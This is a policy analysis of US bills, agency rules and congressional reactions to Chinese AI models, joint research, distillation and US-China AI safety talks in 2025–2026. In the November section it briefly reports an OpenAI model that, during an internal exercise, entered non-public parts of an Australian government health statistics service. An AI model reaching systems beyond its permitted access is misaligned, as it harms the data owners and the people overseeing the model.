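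| Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Huizenga (R), Moolenaar (R) | Foreign people and companies | Public listing, export blacklist, sanctions | Training that the model's owner allows | Approved by House Foreign Affairs, April 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Gottheimer (D), LaLota (R) | Federal agencies | None known | Police work, national security, security research | Introduced October 2026 |

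### Hawley's ban

Hawley's bill would bar Americans from intentionally doing AI research or development in China, or anywhere "in collaboration with an entity of concern". That term covers every university, research institution and company organised under Chinese law, including those in Hong Kong and Macau. The bill has no exception for published work, basic science or safety.

A separate clause forbids sending information about AI research directly to a Chinese institution or receiving it from one. An American who found a dangerous flaw in DeepSeek's model and emailed the company about the research would probably violate this clause. The bill also defines AI to include almost any process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which would cover much ordinary software.

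The bill would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It defines technology to include software, so downloading a Chinese open-weight model would probably count as an import. Wilful violations of the import ban would carry the criminal penalties of export control law, which go up to 20 years in prison. Joint research would bring fines, the loss of existing federal grants and contracts, and five years without federal assistance. A permanent resident convicted of joint research could also face deportation, because the bill adds the offence to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law.

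Hawley introduced the bill days after DeepSeek's R1 shook American technology stocks. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, the senator's office argued that American economic superiority meant "cutting China off from American ingenuity". The office described a ban on American companies working with Chinese companies, but the bill's text also covers individual professors and Chinese universities.

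The ban in Hawley's bill would cut Americans off from Chinese work they benefit from, including the open-weight models that Airbnb and DoorDash use. A defender of the bill could say that AI methods have so many uses that nobody can reliably separate harmless joint research from the harmful kind, which is a fair point about some research. Hawley has had little success persuading colleagues. AIP's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* listed no co-sponsors and no action on the bill after its introduction.

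### Chinese models in government

The No DeepSeek Act has much broader support. Eighteen House members from both parties sponsored it in February 2025, and Senators Jacky Rosen, Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version, *S. 765* (2025), three weeks later. The bill would give the White House budget office 60 days to write rules removing the "DeepSeek application", and any successor from High-Flyer, from federal computers. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek's weights may not count as an "application", so an agency that ran the weights on an American server, with little risk of sending data to China, might still comply with the bill.

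The No Adversarial AI Act covers every Chinese developer. A federal council would list AI produced by a foreign adversary, and agencies would have to "review and consider" removing it. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced the bill in the Senate. MeriTalk reported that Moolenaar justified the bill by saying the United States was in "a new Cold War" with AI at the centre.

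An agency head acting alone could approve an exception for a banned model and would only have to notify Congress and the budget office in writing, although MeriTalk also wrote that agencies would need approval from both. The list is to contain AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", which the bill defines as a country, so DeepSeek's lawyers could argue that the list doesn't cover models from a private company. A separate definition covers companies, but the sponsors did not use it in the instructions for the list.

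Some states and federal agencies restricted the use of DeepSeek before Congress acted. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The Navy and NASA told their staff not to use it that winter, and parts of the Commerce Department had done the same by March. CAISI, which is part of Commerce, still published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September.

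The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), section 1651 of the Senate's draft NDAA for fiscal 2027 would bar the Pentagon from buying or using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. It would also cover "derivative models", meaning models substantially derived from a restricted one by further training, distillation, compression or merging.

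Section 1651 is not yet law, and whether it passes depends on disputes that have little to do with China. The House passed its version of the NDAA by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, and most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version for the same reason a week earlier. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed text with a Senate committee's version.

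The China FIREWALL Act would extend the procurement rules to every federal agency and to software built on a Chinese model. Zhou expects companies that sell to the government to respond to such rules by dropping Chinese models from their other products too. The sponsors would probably welcome that. They can also cite Anysphere's undisclosed use of a Moonshot AI model in support of the bill.

The rule on derivatives is more troublesome for developers of open models, because they often build on each other's work. An American model trained partly on answers from Alibaba's Qwen might count as "substantially" derived from it, and the developer would need to know whether it did before bidding for a contract.

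### Research money

The SAFE Research Act would have affected far more scientists than any of the rules on government computers. As Moolenaar offered it in August 2025, it had four main parts:

- No federal agency could give a university researcher a grant in science, technology, engineering or mathematics if the researcher, or a research collaborator, had an "affiliation" with a "hostile foreign entity". This applied to affiliations at the time of application and in the previous five years, except those that ended within 90 days of the act becoming law.
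- The Pentagon could not fund a university that maintained a research or teaching partnership with such an entity.
- Applicants would have to disclose five years of collaborators, conferences and travel connected with China or another adversary country.
- For five years after a grant ended, its recipient would need a senior official's written permission to share unpublished results or "expertise" with such an entity.

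The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said in its September 2025 announcement that the bill would stop money going to those who "collaborate with China's military and intelligence services". The bill's definitions cover much more. An "affiliation" is any agreement or any research or teaching relationship. An organisation is "hostile" if it is on one of 12 government lists. It is also "hostile" if it is subject to an adversary government's "jurisdiction or influence", as every organisation in China is, and supports one of several functions, including the "development, production, testing, or proliferation" of critical technologies.

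The House attached the act to the NDAA on 10 September 2025. According to AIP, universities objected that the act's "enormously broad definitions" would force them to end links with many foreign institutions to keep federal funding. The act included a 90-day grace period and allowed waivers, but an official of at least assistant secretary's rank had to decide each waiver, and American universities have thousands of collaborations with China.

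The Association of American Universities (AAU) also complained that no committee had debated the bill or revised its wording. A detailed review might have caught some of the problems with the definitions.

Two publishers' associations, STM and AAP (2025), quoted the Pentagon's warning that restricting open research was "likely to be counterproductive" to its mission. The Select Committee answers that the most valuable knowledge never gets published. That would justify the bill's limits on sharing unpublished results, but it is a much weaker reason to punish someone for writing a public paper.

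The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) warned that without a clear definition of "affiliation", enforcement could be arbitrary and biased. It cited the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that led to investigations of many scientists of Chinese descent. Although the bill applies to everyone regardless of ancestry, scientists who studied or taught in China are more likely to have the ties it penalises, and a definition that begins "any affiliation" gives officials plenty of discretion.

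Some opponents may have overstated the bill's reach. BioCentury (2025) wrote that it would bar work like a new study of 8,575 tumours by researchers at the National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities. But the August text covered grants to people at universities, and the institute's scientists are government employees. A better example would be an American professor with a federal grant who joined the same study.

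House and Senate negotiators left the act out of the final NDAA in December 2025. AIP reported that they also dropped a Senate provision that would have barred universities doing Pentagon-funded research from having contracts with China or certain foreign entities. The Asian American Scholar Forum credited the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus with leading the opposition. The universities' lobbying probably mattered too, since scientific societies such as the American Physical Society supported them.

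Moolenaar's replacement, the Securing Innovation Act, meets many of the objections. It replaces the broad definition of hostility with 14 named government lists, although officials could designate others. It also restricts only what researchers do with federal money, so a professor would not lose a cancer grant because of an unrelated paper. Moolenaar presented it as a way to turn the Trump administration's research security measures into law, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer-Funded Research from China* (2026). A Senate bill, S. 2755, is broader in one respect. Congress.wiki's *Protecting American Research and Talent Act* suggests that universities where foreign students make up 15% or more of enrolment might be ineligible for the bill's waivers.

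The National Science Foundation then adopted much of Moolenaar's approach without waiting for Congress. In July 2026 it announced that its grants could not pay for research with organisations on the government's restricted lists. Leading researchers on its grants also may not hold posts at those organisations or accept research support from them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). A future director could reverse the policy, so Moolenaar still has a reason to pursue a law.

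### Distillation

The Model Theft Act has advanced further than any other current bill on Chinese AI. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The vote came the day before the White House memo on distillation, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The full House had still not passed the bill in November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it to give American companies more time to develop their models safely.

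The bill, as introduced, would work roughly like this:

1. Within 180 days the State Department and other agencies would identify which foreign organisations had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and which had sold the accounts used in them.
2. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress within 210 days and update them annually for three years.
3. The government would publish a list of attackers, and could put them on the export blacklist or impose sanctions.

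The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031. Supporters consider that a small cost for closing a gap in export controls. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that a Chinese company can get around the controls on chips by distilling an American model instead of training its own.

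Critics mostly object to the bill's definition of an attack, which includes getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms of service that prohibit training another model on the outputs. Any one of these is enough, so a French company that paid for an account under its own name and trained a small model on the answers could end up on the same list as a company that ran thousands of fake accounts. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the bill, relayed a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

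The sponsors tried to protect ordinary research by exempting training that the model's owner permits, which the bill describes as a legitimate research method. But American AI companies can rewrite their terms at any time, so they would still decide which conduct could expose foreign competitors to sanctions.

Critics also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each organisation it lists. Officials might reply that this would reveal how they detect the attacks. But the apparent dating errors in the agencies' September advisory on distillation strengthen the critics' case, because a company that could see the evidence could point out such mistakes.

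American companies' own defences may make the bill less necessary. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99%. But it also warned that distillers would move to less protected companies, which suggests that one company's defences are not enough. A more modest bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

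Another bill addresses the lack of good American alternatives. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### One safety test under every measure

Suppose a professor at an American university and a colleague at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance want to measure how often an open-weight model helps users make dangerous chemicals. Each downloads the model and asks it the same 500 questions. They then compare scores and publish a joint paper along with the questions. This is generally legal today because of the fundamental research exclusion, unless NASA funds the work.

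| Measure | Effect on the test | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's Decoupling Act | Bars it | "In collaboration with an entity of concern" |
| SAFE Research Act | Allows it, but probably costs the professor federal grants | "Affiliation" and "hostile foreign entity" |
| Securing Innovation Act and the National Science Foundation's policy | Defund it only if the institute or the colleague is covered | The government's restricted lists |
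| Model Theft Act | Leaves it alone | "Closed-source AI model" |
| No DeepSeek, No Adversarial AI and China FIREWALL Acts | Leave it alone | They bind federal agencies |
| NDAA for 2026 and section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 draft | Leave it alone unless it involves the Pentagon's systems or contracts | They bind the Pentagon |

Hawley's bill would apply even if a private foundation paid for everything and the model came from an American company. The Beijing institute is a Chinese research institution, and the test counts as research, which the bill defines as "systematic study" of an AI system. The professor could be fined up to $1 million. Sending the colleague a spreadsheet of results would break the separate ban on transferring information.

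The SAFE Research Act would not forbid the paper, but the joint work would give the professor an affiliation with the institute. The institute is subject to Chinese jurisdiction and tests AI for safety. That testing could make it a "hostile foreign entity" if AI counts as a critical technology, as it does on the US government's list of critical and emerging technologies. The professor could then lose access to federal grants, including grants for unrelated work, for up to five years after the affiliation ended.

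Read literally, the act could also affect an American who had never dealt with the institute but worked with the professor, because that American would have a research collaborator affiliated with a hostile entity. An agency might not enforce the rule that way, but a cautious university lawyer would have to consider that possibility.

Under the Securing Innovation Act, the professor could go ahead with private money whatever the institute's status. Whether the professor could use federal money would depend on whether the institute was on a restricted list or the colleague was "associated" with a listed organisation. The bill doesn't define "associated", so a Chinese scientist's second post at a listed university might count. If the colleague worked instead at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the Entity List, the professor would need a waiver to use a federal grant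 for the test.

The Model Theft Act would become relevant if the researchers added a closed American model for comparison. Even if the company did not serve users in China and the colleague got access through a false account, asking 500 questions to measure the model's safety would not be an attack, because the bill covers only extraction meant to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". But safety researchers often use their results to improve a model, and using the American model's refusals to train a Chinese model to refuse the same requests would meet the definition. The critics whom 何 cites want an explicit exemption for safety research, which could cover such a case if Congress decided that safer Chinese models were worth the exception.

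## How has Congress reacted to AI safety talks with Chinese experts and officials?

Most of the proposed bills would not restrict conversations about AI safety, but members of Congress can make them politically risky without passing a law. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders publicly discussed the dangers of AI with two Chinese scientists, and several prominent Republicans treated the discussion as a threat to the country. In May, President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping, China's leader, to start government talks on some of the same dangers. Those talks seem to have met far less hostility in Congress, and a group of House Democrats urged the administration to make them more substantive.

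### Geneva, May 2024

The Biden administration held the first government talks with China on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology.

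AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with an agreement later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. This may give the meeting too much credit, since American diplomats had also sought that commitment through other channels. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

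Asia Society blames the stall on a lack of technical expertise. The complaints in Geneva suggest that the talks also stalled because China wanted relief from technology controls, which the United States had no intention of trading for a safety dialogue. That disagreement remained when the talks resumed under Trump.

### The Sanders panel

Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, held his panel on the evening of 29 April 2026. It lasted about 75 minutes and anyone could watch it live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean, and Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined online from China. The other guests were Max Tegmark and David Krueger.

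Sanders began by asking whether well-known scientists were exaggerating the danger of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. None of the four thought this estimate was too high, and Tegmark thought the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI was probably a lot higher. Krueger said the field was in "acute crisis" after three years of warnings that had led to little government action.

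A transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows that the two Chinese guests spoke in fairly general terms. Zeng, one of the two, said nobody yet had the evidence or a practical method to keep a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans, from causing a catastrophe. His institute had sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for every one, so he called AI "a mirror".

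Zeng also used mathematics to argue that completely safe AI may be impossible. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can settle every mathematical question, and Zeng inferred that developers can only make AI as safe as possible. The analogy is loose, because an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular system has a particular property.

Sanders asked Xue how China regulates AI. Xue said that officials write rules quickly and fix gaps later, work with companies to find risks, and avoid heavy punishment unless the public interest is in clear danger. He admitted that the system had weaknesses. He also said that recent rules were meant to make online information accurate, but he did not mention the political censorship that Chinese law also requires, which left viewers with a rather flattering account.

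Xue addressed US-China relations more directly, calling the idea of an AI race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative" and saying the real race was a global one to build the best model that is also safe. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* noted that Sanders' call for cooperation put him at odds with both parties, whose leaders usually describe AI as a race against China.

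The panel was publicly livestreamed and discussed published research, existing regulations and broad principles, so nothing Xue or Zeng said or heard there would have helped a Chinese laboratory build a better model.

### The attacks on Sanders

Criticism began two days before the panel, when Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, posted on X that Tsinghua had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. He wrote that Sanders wanted to hand China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI. Harrigan contrasted this with Beijing's recent decision to block Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had already moved to Singapore. Beijing had also kept the founders from leaving China during the review.

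Fox News (2026) quoted Harrigan's post alongside a milder objection from Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Sobolik said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI, though he thought them overstated, but objected to partnering with "foreign adversaries" to discuss them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Particle News reported that Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, told Fox Business that Sanders was a threat to national security. It noted that nobody had publicly identified an intelligence breach. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called Sanders's approach "crazy" in a Fox interview, citing China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft.

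Opinion writers also criticized Sanders. The Washington Post said in an editorial, "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", that Xue and Zeng had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. Xue did mention the UN's efforts, but he listed them among those that were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Butler, in *Bernie the Dupe*, a column for the Wall Street Journal's opinion newsletter, called Sanders China's "useful AI idiot". Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026) accused him of waving "the flag of AI surrender". Despite that title, the Chinese experts had stayed in China.

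There is a reasonable argument about influence behind the insults. Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry, and at the panel he said he had worked on it with Zeng. Neither could easily have criticised his own government in front of a foreign senator and a camera. Sanders also wants to slow American AI development, and a slowdown that applied only to American companies would help Chinese ones. An adviser to Beijing therefore has an interest in convincing Americans that there is no race, whatever he privately thinks.

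Still, the argument supports telling viewers who the speakers are and inviting someone to challenge them, but not calling the event a security threat. Zeng's position also fits poorly with the theory that the guests wanted only America to slow down. He said "we should stop superintelligence" and made no exception for Chinese developers.

McCormick's objection is the least applicable to the panel. Espionage and theft are good reasons to be careful about laboratory visits, unpublished code and private test results, but the panel was livestreamed publicly, so there was nothing to steal.

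Sanders had replied on the day of the event to Bessent and to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had also complained about the Chinese guests, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He said that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together as well. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks all contact is disloyal, but it does less to address the worry about influence, because no one would mistake Xi for an independent expert, as they might a Chinese scientist.

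### The allegation about data centres

Some critics went beyond calling Sanders naive. After Trump's May trip to Beijing, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* alleged that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centres through Sanders. That allegation is much more serious than a complaint about whom he invited, and proving it would take evidence of Chinese money, instructions or coordinated publicity.

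Sanders's campaign began before the panel, so the panel is not that evidence. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented their Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March, five weeks before he questioned Xue and Zeng. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a broader regulatory law. Sanders's office said the bill was designed to slow AI down, and Sanders has given domestic reasons for wanting that, including jobs, privacy and the environment.

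China would probably welcome fewer American data centres, and its propagandists may well try to encourage the people who oppose them. The FBI could reasonably investigate that. But a shared interest doesn't show that anyone in Beijing is directing an American campaign, just as Beijing's dislike of chip controls doesn't show that it directs the American companies that lobby against them.

### Bessent becomes the negotiator

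Sanders had told the panel's audience that Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI safety at their coming summit. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering putting AI on the agenda. On 11 May Sanders welcomed the plan in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He asked for scientists to be free to share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous behaviour, for models to be safe and effective, and for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

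Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. Bessent called talks on "AI protocols" one of the trip's three most important achievements, according to AI Safety China. Little more than two weeks earlier, he had attacked Sanders for inviting Chinese experts to discuss AI safety.

Bessent's two positions conflict less than they seem to. In April he objected to foreigners having a say in the rules that govern AI. The talks he described in May would not change American rules and would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs.

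That aim ought to appeal to the Select Committee, which worries about criminals using Chinese models for cyberattacks. A bill that keeps such models off federal computers won't stop criminals abroad from using them.

Conservatives in Washington reacted calmly to the summit. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) noted that it produced few major new deals and left strategic competition unchanged. The paper expected future meetings to focus on managing tensions and limiting risks, which is close to what Sanders said he wanted from cooperation on AI. Townhall published its column about Sanders's "surrender" on 14 May, while Trump was meeting Xi in Beijing.

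The Trump-Xi summit gave critics little to attack. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no explicit mention of technological competition in either government's account of the meeting. China announced an AI dialogue but gave no details of its scope.

### September: the Democrats' letter and the incident channel

Bessent had said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest. China never confirmed that timetable, and the first session took place in September.

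On 18 September, two days before it began, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, led the letter with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, both of California. They argued that the United States and China had "no reliable means" to warn each other about AI risks or deal with them jointly. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four requests, which went well beyond an emergency telephone line.

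Not all the signatories favour a softer line on China. Meeks and another signatory, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, had attacked Trump in February for being too soft on Beijing. They evidently see no contradiction between opposing trade concessions and wanting the two governments to talk about a runaway AI model or an engineered pathogen. No Republican signed. Neither did Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the Select Committee, though members leave their names off letters for many reasons.

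Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters on Sunday 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent suggested the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel without the force of a treaty.

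Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which China has wanted to reopen more consistently than anything else. By keeping them out, the administration avoided the concession that would have caused it the most trouble in Congress, where both parties want strict controls. It also left unresolved the complaint about the controls that Chinese diplomats had brought to Geneva.

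China's commerce ministry later called the session the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held within their regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The named participants were finance and trade officials. Working-level teams continued the talks on Monday, but the accounts of the meeting do not mention CAISI.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to set up the incident channel and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, found no major breakthroughs but quoted a Chinese analyst who thought the working-level arrangements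 could make relations more durable.

The White House called the new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry continued to call the forum the AI dialogue. The White House's term is confusing because Sanders and Zeng use "superintelligence" to mean a future system that surpasses humans, which they want to stop, while the administration uses it to mean advanced AI in general, in which it wants the United States to lead.

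### November: did the dialogue meet?

Bessent explained the plan for November in a speech in New York on the 10th. The two sides would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models and set up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews copy of the story, quotes him as saying the testing exchange would concern advanced models "before their release". It adds that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

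Exchanging testing methods would be technical contact between the governments and reveal more than anything discussed on Sanders's panel. In its public summary, the Chinese government mentioned only AI's risks and benefits, so it isn't clear that China had agreed to Bessent's agenda.

The alert channel was also unfinished. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what a government should do after receiving an alert. The same story describes a case that shows why it matters which incidents qualify. During an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. An official could argue for or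 against alerting China to such an incident, and would have to decide quickly if the model were still running.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If the two governments put this into practice, it would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to a much wider range of decisions. So far the evidence for the agreement is largely Bessent's description, and he did not specify what counts as "major" or how either side could check compliance.

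Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, and there is no public list of delegates. The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen may have replaced a separate session, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Specialists may also have met without publicity. There is no public sign that CAISI took part in any of the 2026 talks, even though Bessent wanted them to cover testing.

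Measured against the House Democrats' four requests, the results by late November were uneven:

| What the Democrats asked for | Publicly known result |
|---|---|
| Shared safety standards and red lines | A principle on human involvement in military decisions; a planned exchange of testing methods |
| A standing channel for crises and anomalous events | Agreed in September, with no published threshold or staffing |
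| Action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties | An American aim since May, with no announced agreement |
| Dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers | Not among the announced measures |

The fourth request, for dialogue between researchers, is similar to what Sanders organised in April. Meeks and his colleagues asked the administration to "facilitate" this dialogue, which would give the scientists official backing that Sanders could not provide.

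### Why the panel met more hostility

The Associated Press and Reuters reports on the summits contain no congressional attacks on the administration's AI dialogue like those Crawford and McCormick made on Sanders. This is only weak evidence that Congress was silent, since reporters covering a summit may not have asked members about the dialogue. Still, the difference in tone is large enough to need an explanation, and the danger of a leak doesn't provide one. Sanders's panel shared nothing confidential, while the administration planned to compare testing methods with the Chinese government, so a reaction in proportion to that danger would have been harder on the administration.

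Members may accept the president's right to conduct diplomacy but object to a senator doing it privately. That distinction is sound, because a president can make commitments, has intelligence agencies to advise on what to withhold, and answers for the result. Harrigan's complaint is also consistent with this view, because he objected to China helping to decide American policy, which is different from negotiating with it.

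The record of earlier administrations counts against this explanation, because holding executive office did not protect the Biden or Obama administrations from criticism in Congress. Republicans objected when the Biden administration renewed the science agreement, and House appropriators rebuked President Obama's science office over its 2011 meetings with Chinese officials.

Party loyalty explains those cases better. It fits Crawford, McCormick and Harrigan, who are all Republicans, but not everyone. The 29 Democrats urged a Republican administration to talk to China less than two months before the midterm elections, when they might have been tempted to accuse Trump of weakness. Moolenaar's mockery of dialogue with Beijing applies to Trump's talks as much as to Sanders's panel, though he did not direct it at the president.

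Moolenaar also distrusts Beijing on technology. At an earlier hearing on Chinese AI, he said China would "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot", Quaggin reported in the South China Morning Post. Someone who believes this will expect China to use a safety dialogue to learn about American models or to win relief from chip controls, whoever is president. Keeping the controls out of the September talks addressed the worry about relief, but not the worry that China would learn about American models.

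Sanders's AI proposals probably mattered as much as his party. He had combined his call for cooperation with China with a proposed ban on new data centres, and soon afterwards with a proposed treaty against superintelligence. Fox News devoted a good part of its report on the panel to the data centre bill, which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had already called "idiocy" because he thought it would help China. Trump's talks came with no such proposals. He was wary of new guardrails, and Bessent insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead. A member of Congress who wants the United States to beat China in AI can support an emergency channel between the two countries, but not a proposal to halt AI development.

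Trump had also given hawks less reason to suspect him of going soft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that in the weeks before the May summit, his administration sanctioned Chinese satellite companies and oil refineries and issued the memo on distillation. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved again to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and tries to interest conservatives in AI safety, told Axios that the government must talk to China "from a position of strength". Sanders could not impose sanctions, and probably would not have wanted to before his panel.

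One panel and one president are too few cases to separate these explanations, because Sanders differed from Trump in party, office, aims and publicity at once. Party loyalty and Sanders's plans to slow AI down seem the most important, because they best match what his critics complained about and whom they did not criticize.

In the next Congress, Meeks could use his position as chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee to arrange the talks between researchers that he asked for in September, and the Chinese side might well include Xue. Sanders would not be chairing these talks, and they would not be tied to a ban on data centres, so the reaction might show more clearly how much of the anger in April was about the Chinese guests.

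## Does scrutiny make American officials and researchers avoid contact?

Republican lawmakers attacked Bernie Sanders for talking to two Chinese scientists. A scientist at CAISI or an assistant professor has more to lose from such attacks than a senator does, and critics of the scrutiny argue that such people quietly turn down contact that is legal and useful. There is good evidence that government investigations frightened many scientists of Chinese descent and made some American researchers reluctant to work with China. There is much less evidence that Congress has had this effect on AI safety specialists.

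### How scrutiny could discourage people

Someone invited to a workshop at Tsinghua might worry about several things:

- They might fear criminal charges. Only the Justice Department can bring these, but some members of Congress want it to revive the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022.
- They might fear losing a federal grant. The funding agencies decide this, though a committee chairman can press them by letter.
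- Officials, and people who hope to become officials, might fear for a post or a security clearance.
- They might fear a public attack of the kind Sanders faced.
- Their university's lawyers might advise against going even though the law allows it. A lawyer takes the blame for a violation and gets no credit for a useful conversation.

Only the public attacks come directly from members of Congress. In the other cases Congress can add to the pressure, but somebody else makes the decision.

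Supporters of the scrutiny would also count some of this deterrence as success. Most of the research they object to is legal, so persuading a professor to leave a project with a weapons laboratory means deliberately discouraging lawful activity. Congressional pressure can certainly deter institutions, since eight of the nine joint institutes that the Select Committee pursued directly have closed. It is harder to establish whether fear has spread to people who never received a letter and deterred contact that few lawmakers meant to stop.

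### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

The China Initiative was meant to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned academics who had not disclosed Chinese ties on grant applications. It publicly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen. The best-known defendant, Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lost his laboratory after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

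*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the initiative was ending.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wish to avoid applying for federal grants (asked only of people who had received one) | 45% |
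| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |

When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence. Only 38% cited American officials' attacks on the Chinese government and its policies, the option closest to what members of Congress do in public.

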